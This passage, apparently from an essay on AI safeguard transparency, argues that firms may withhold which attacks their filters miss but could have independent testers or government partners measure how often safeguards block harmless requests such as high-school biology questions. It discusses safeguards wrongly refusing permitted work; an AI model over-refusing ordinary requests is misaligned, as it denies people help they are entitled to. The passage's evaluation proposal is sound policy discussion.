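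Companies have a fair reason to keep some of this private. A list of the attacks that a gate misses would help attackers, although its false-alarm rate for high-school biology would not. An independent tester could check the sensitive figures and publish only a conclusion. Anthropic has promised to give US government partners early access to its models and safeguards. If those partners also measured how many harmless requests each safeguard stops, they could check both sides of the trade-off between misses and false alarms.
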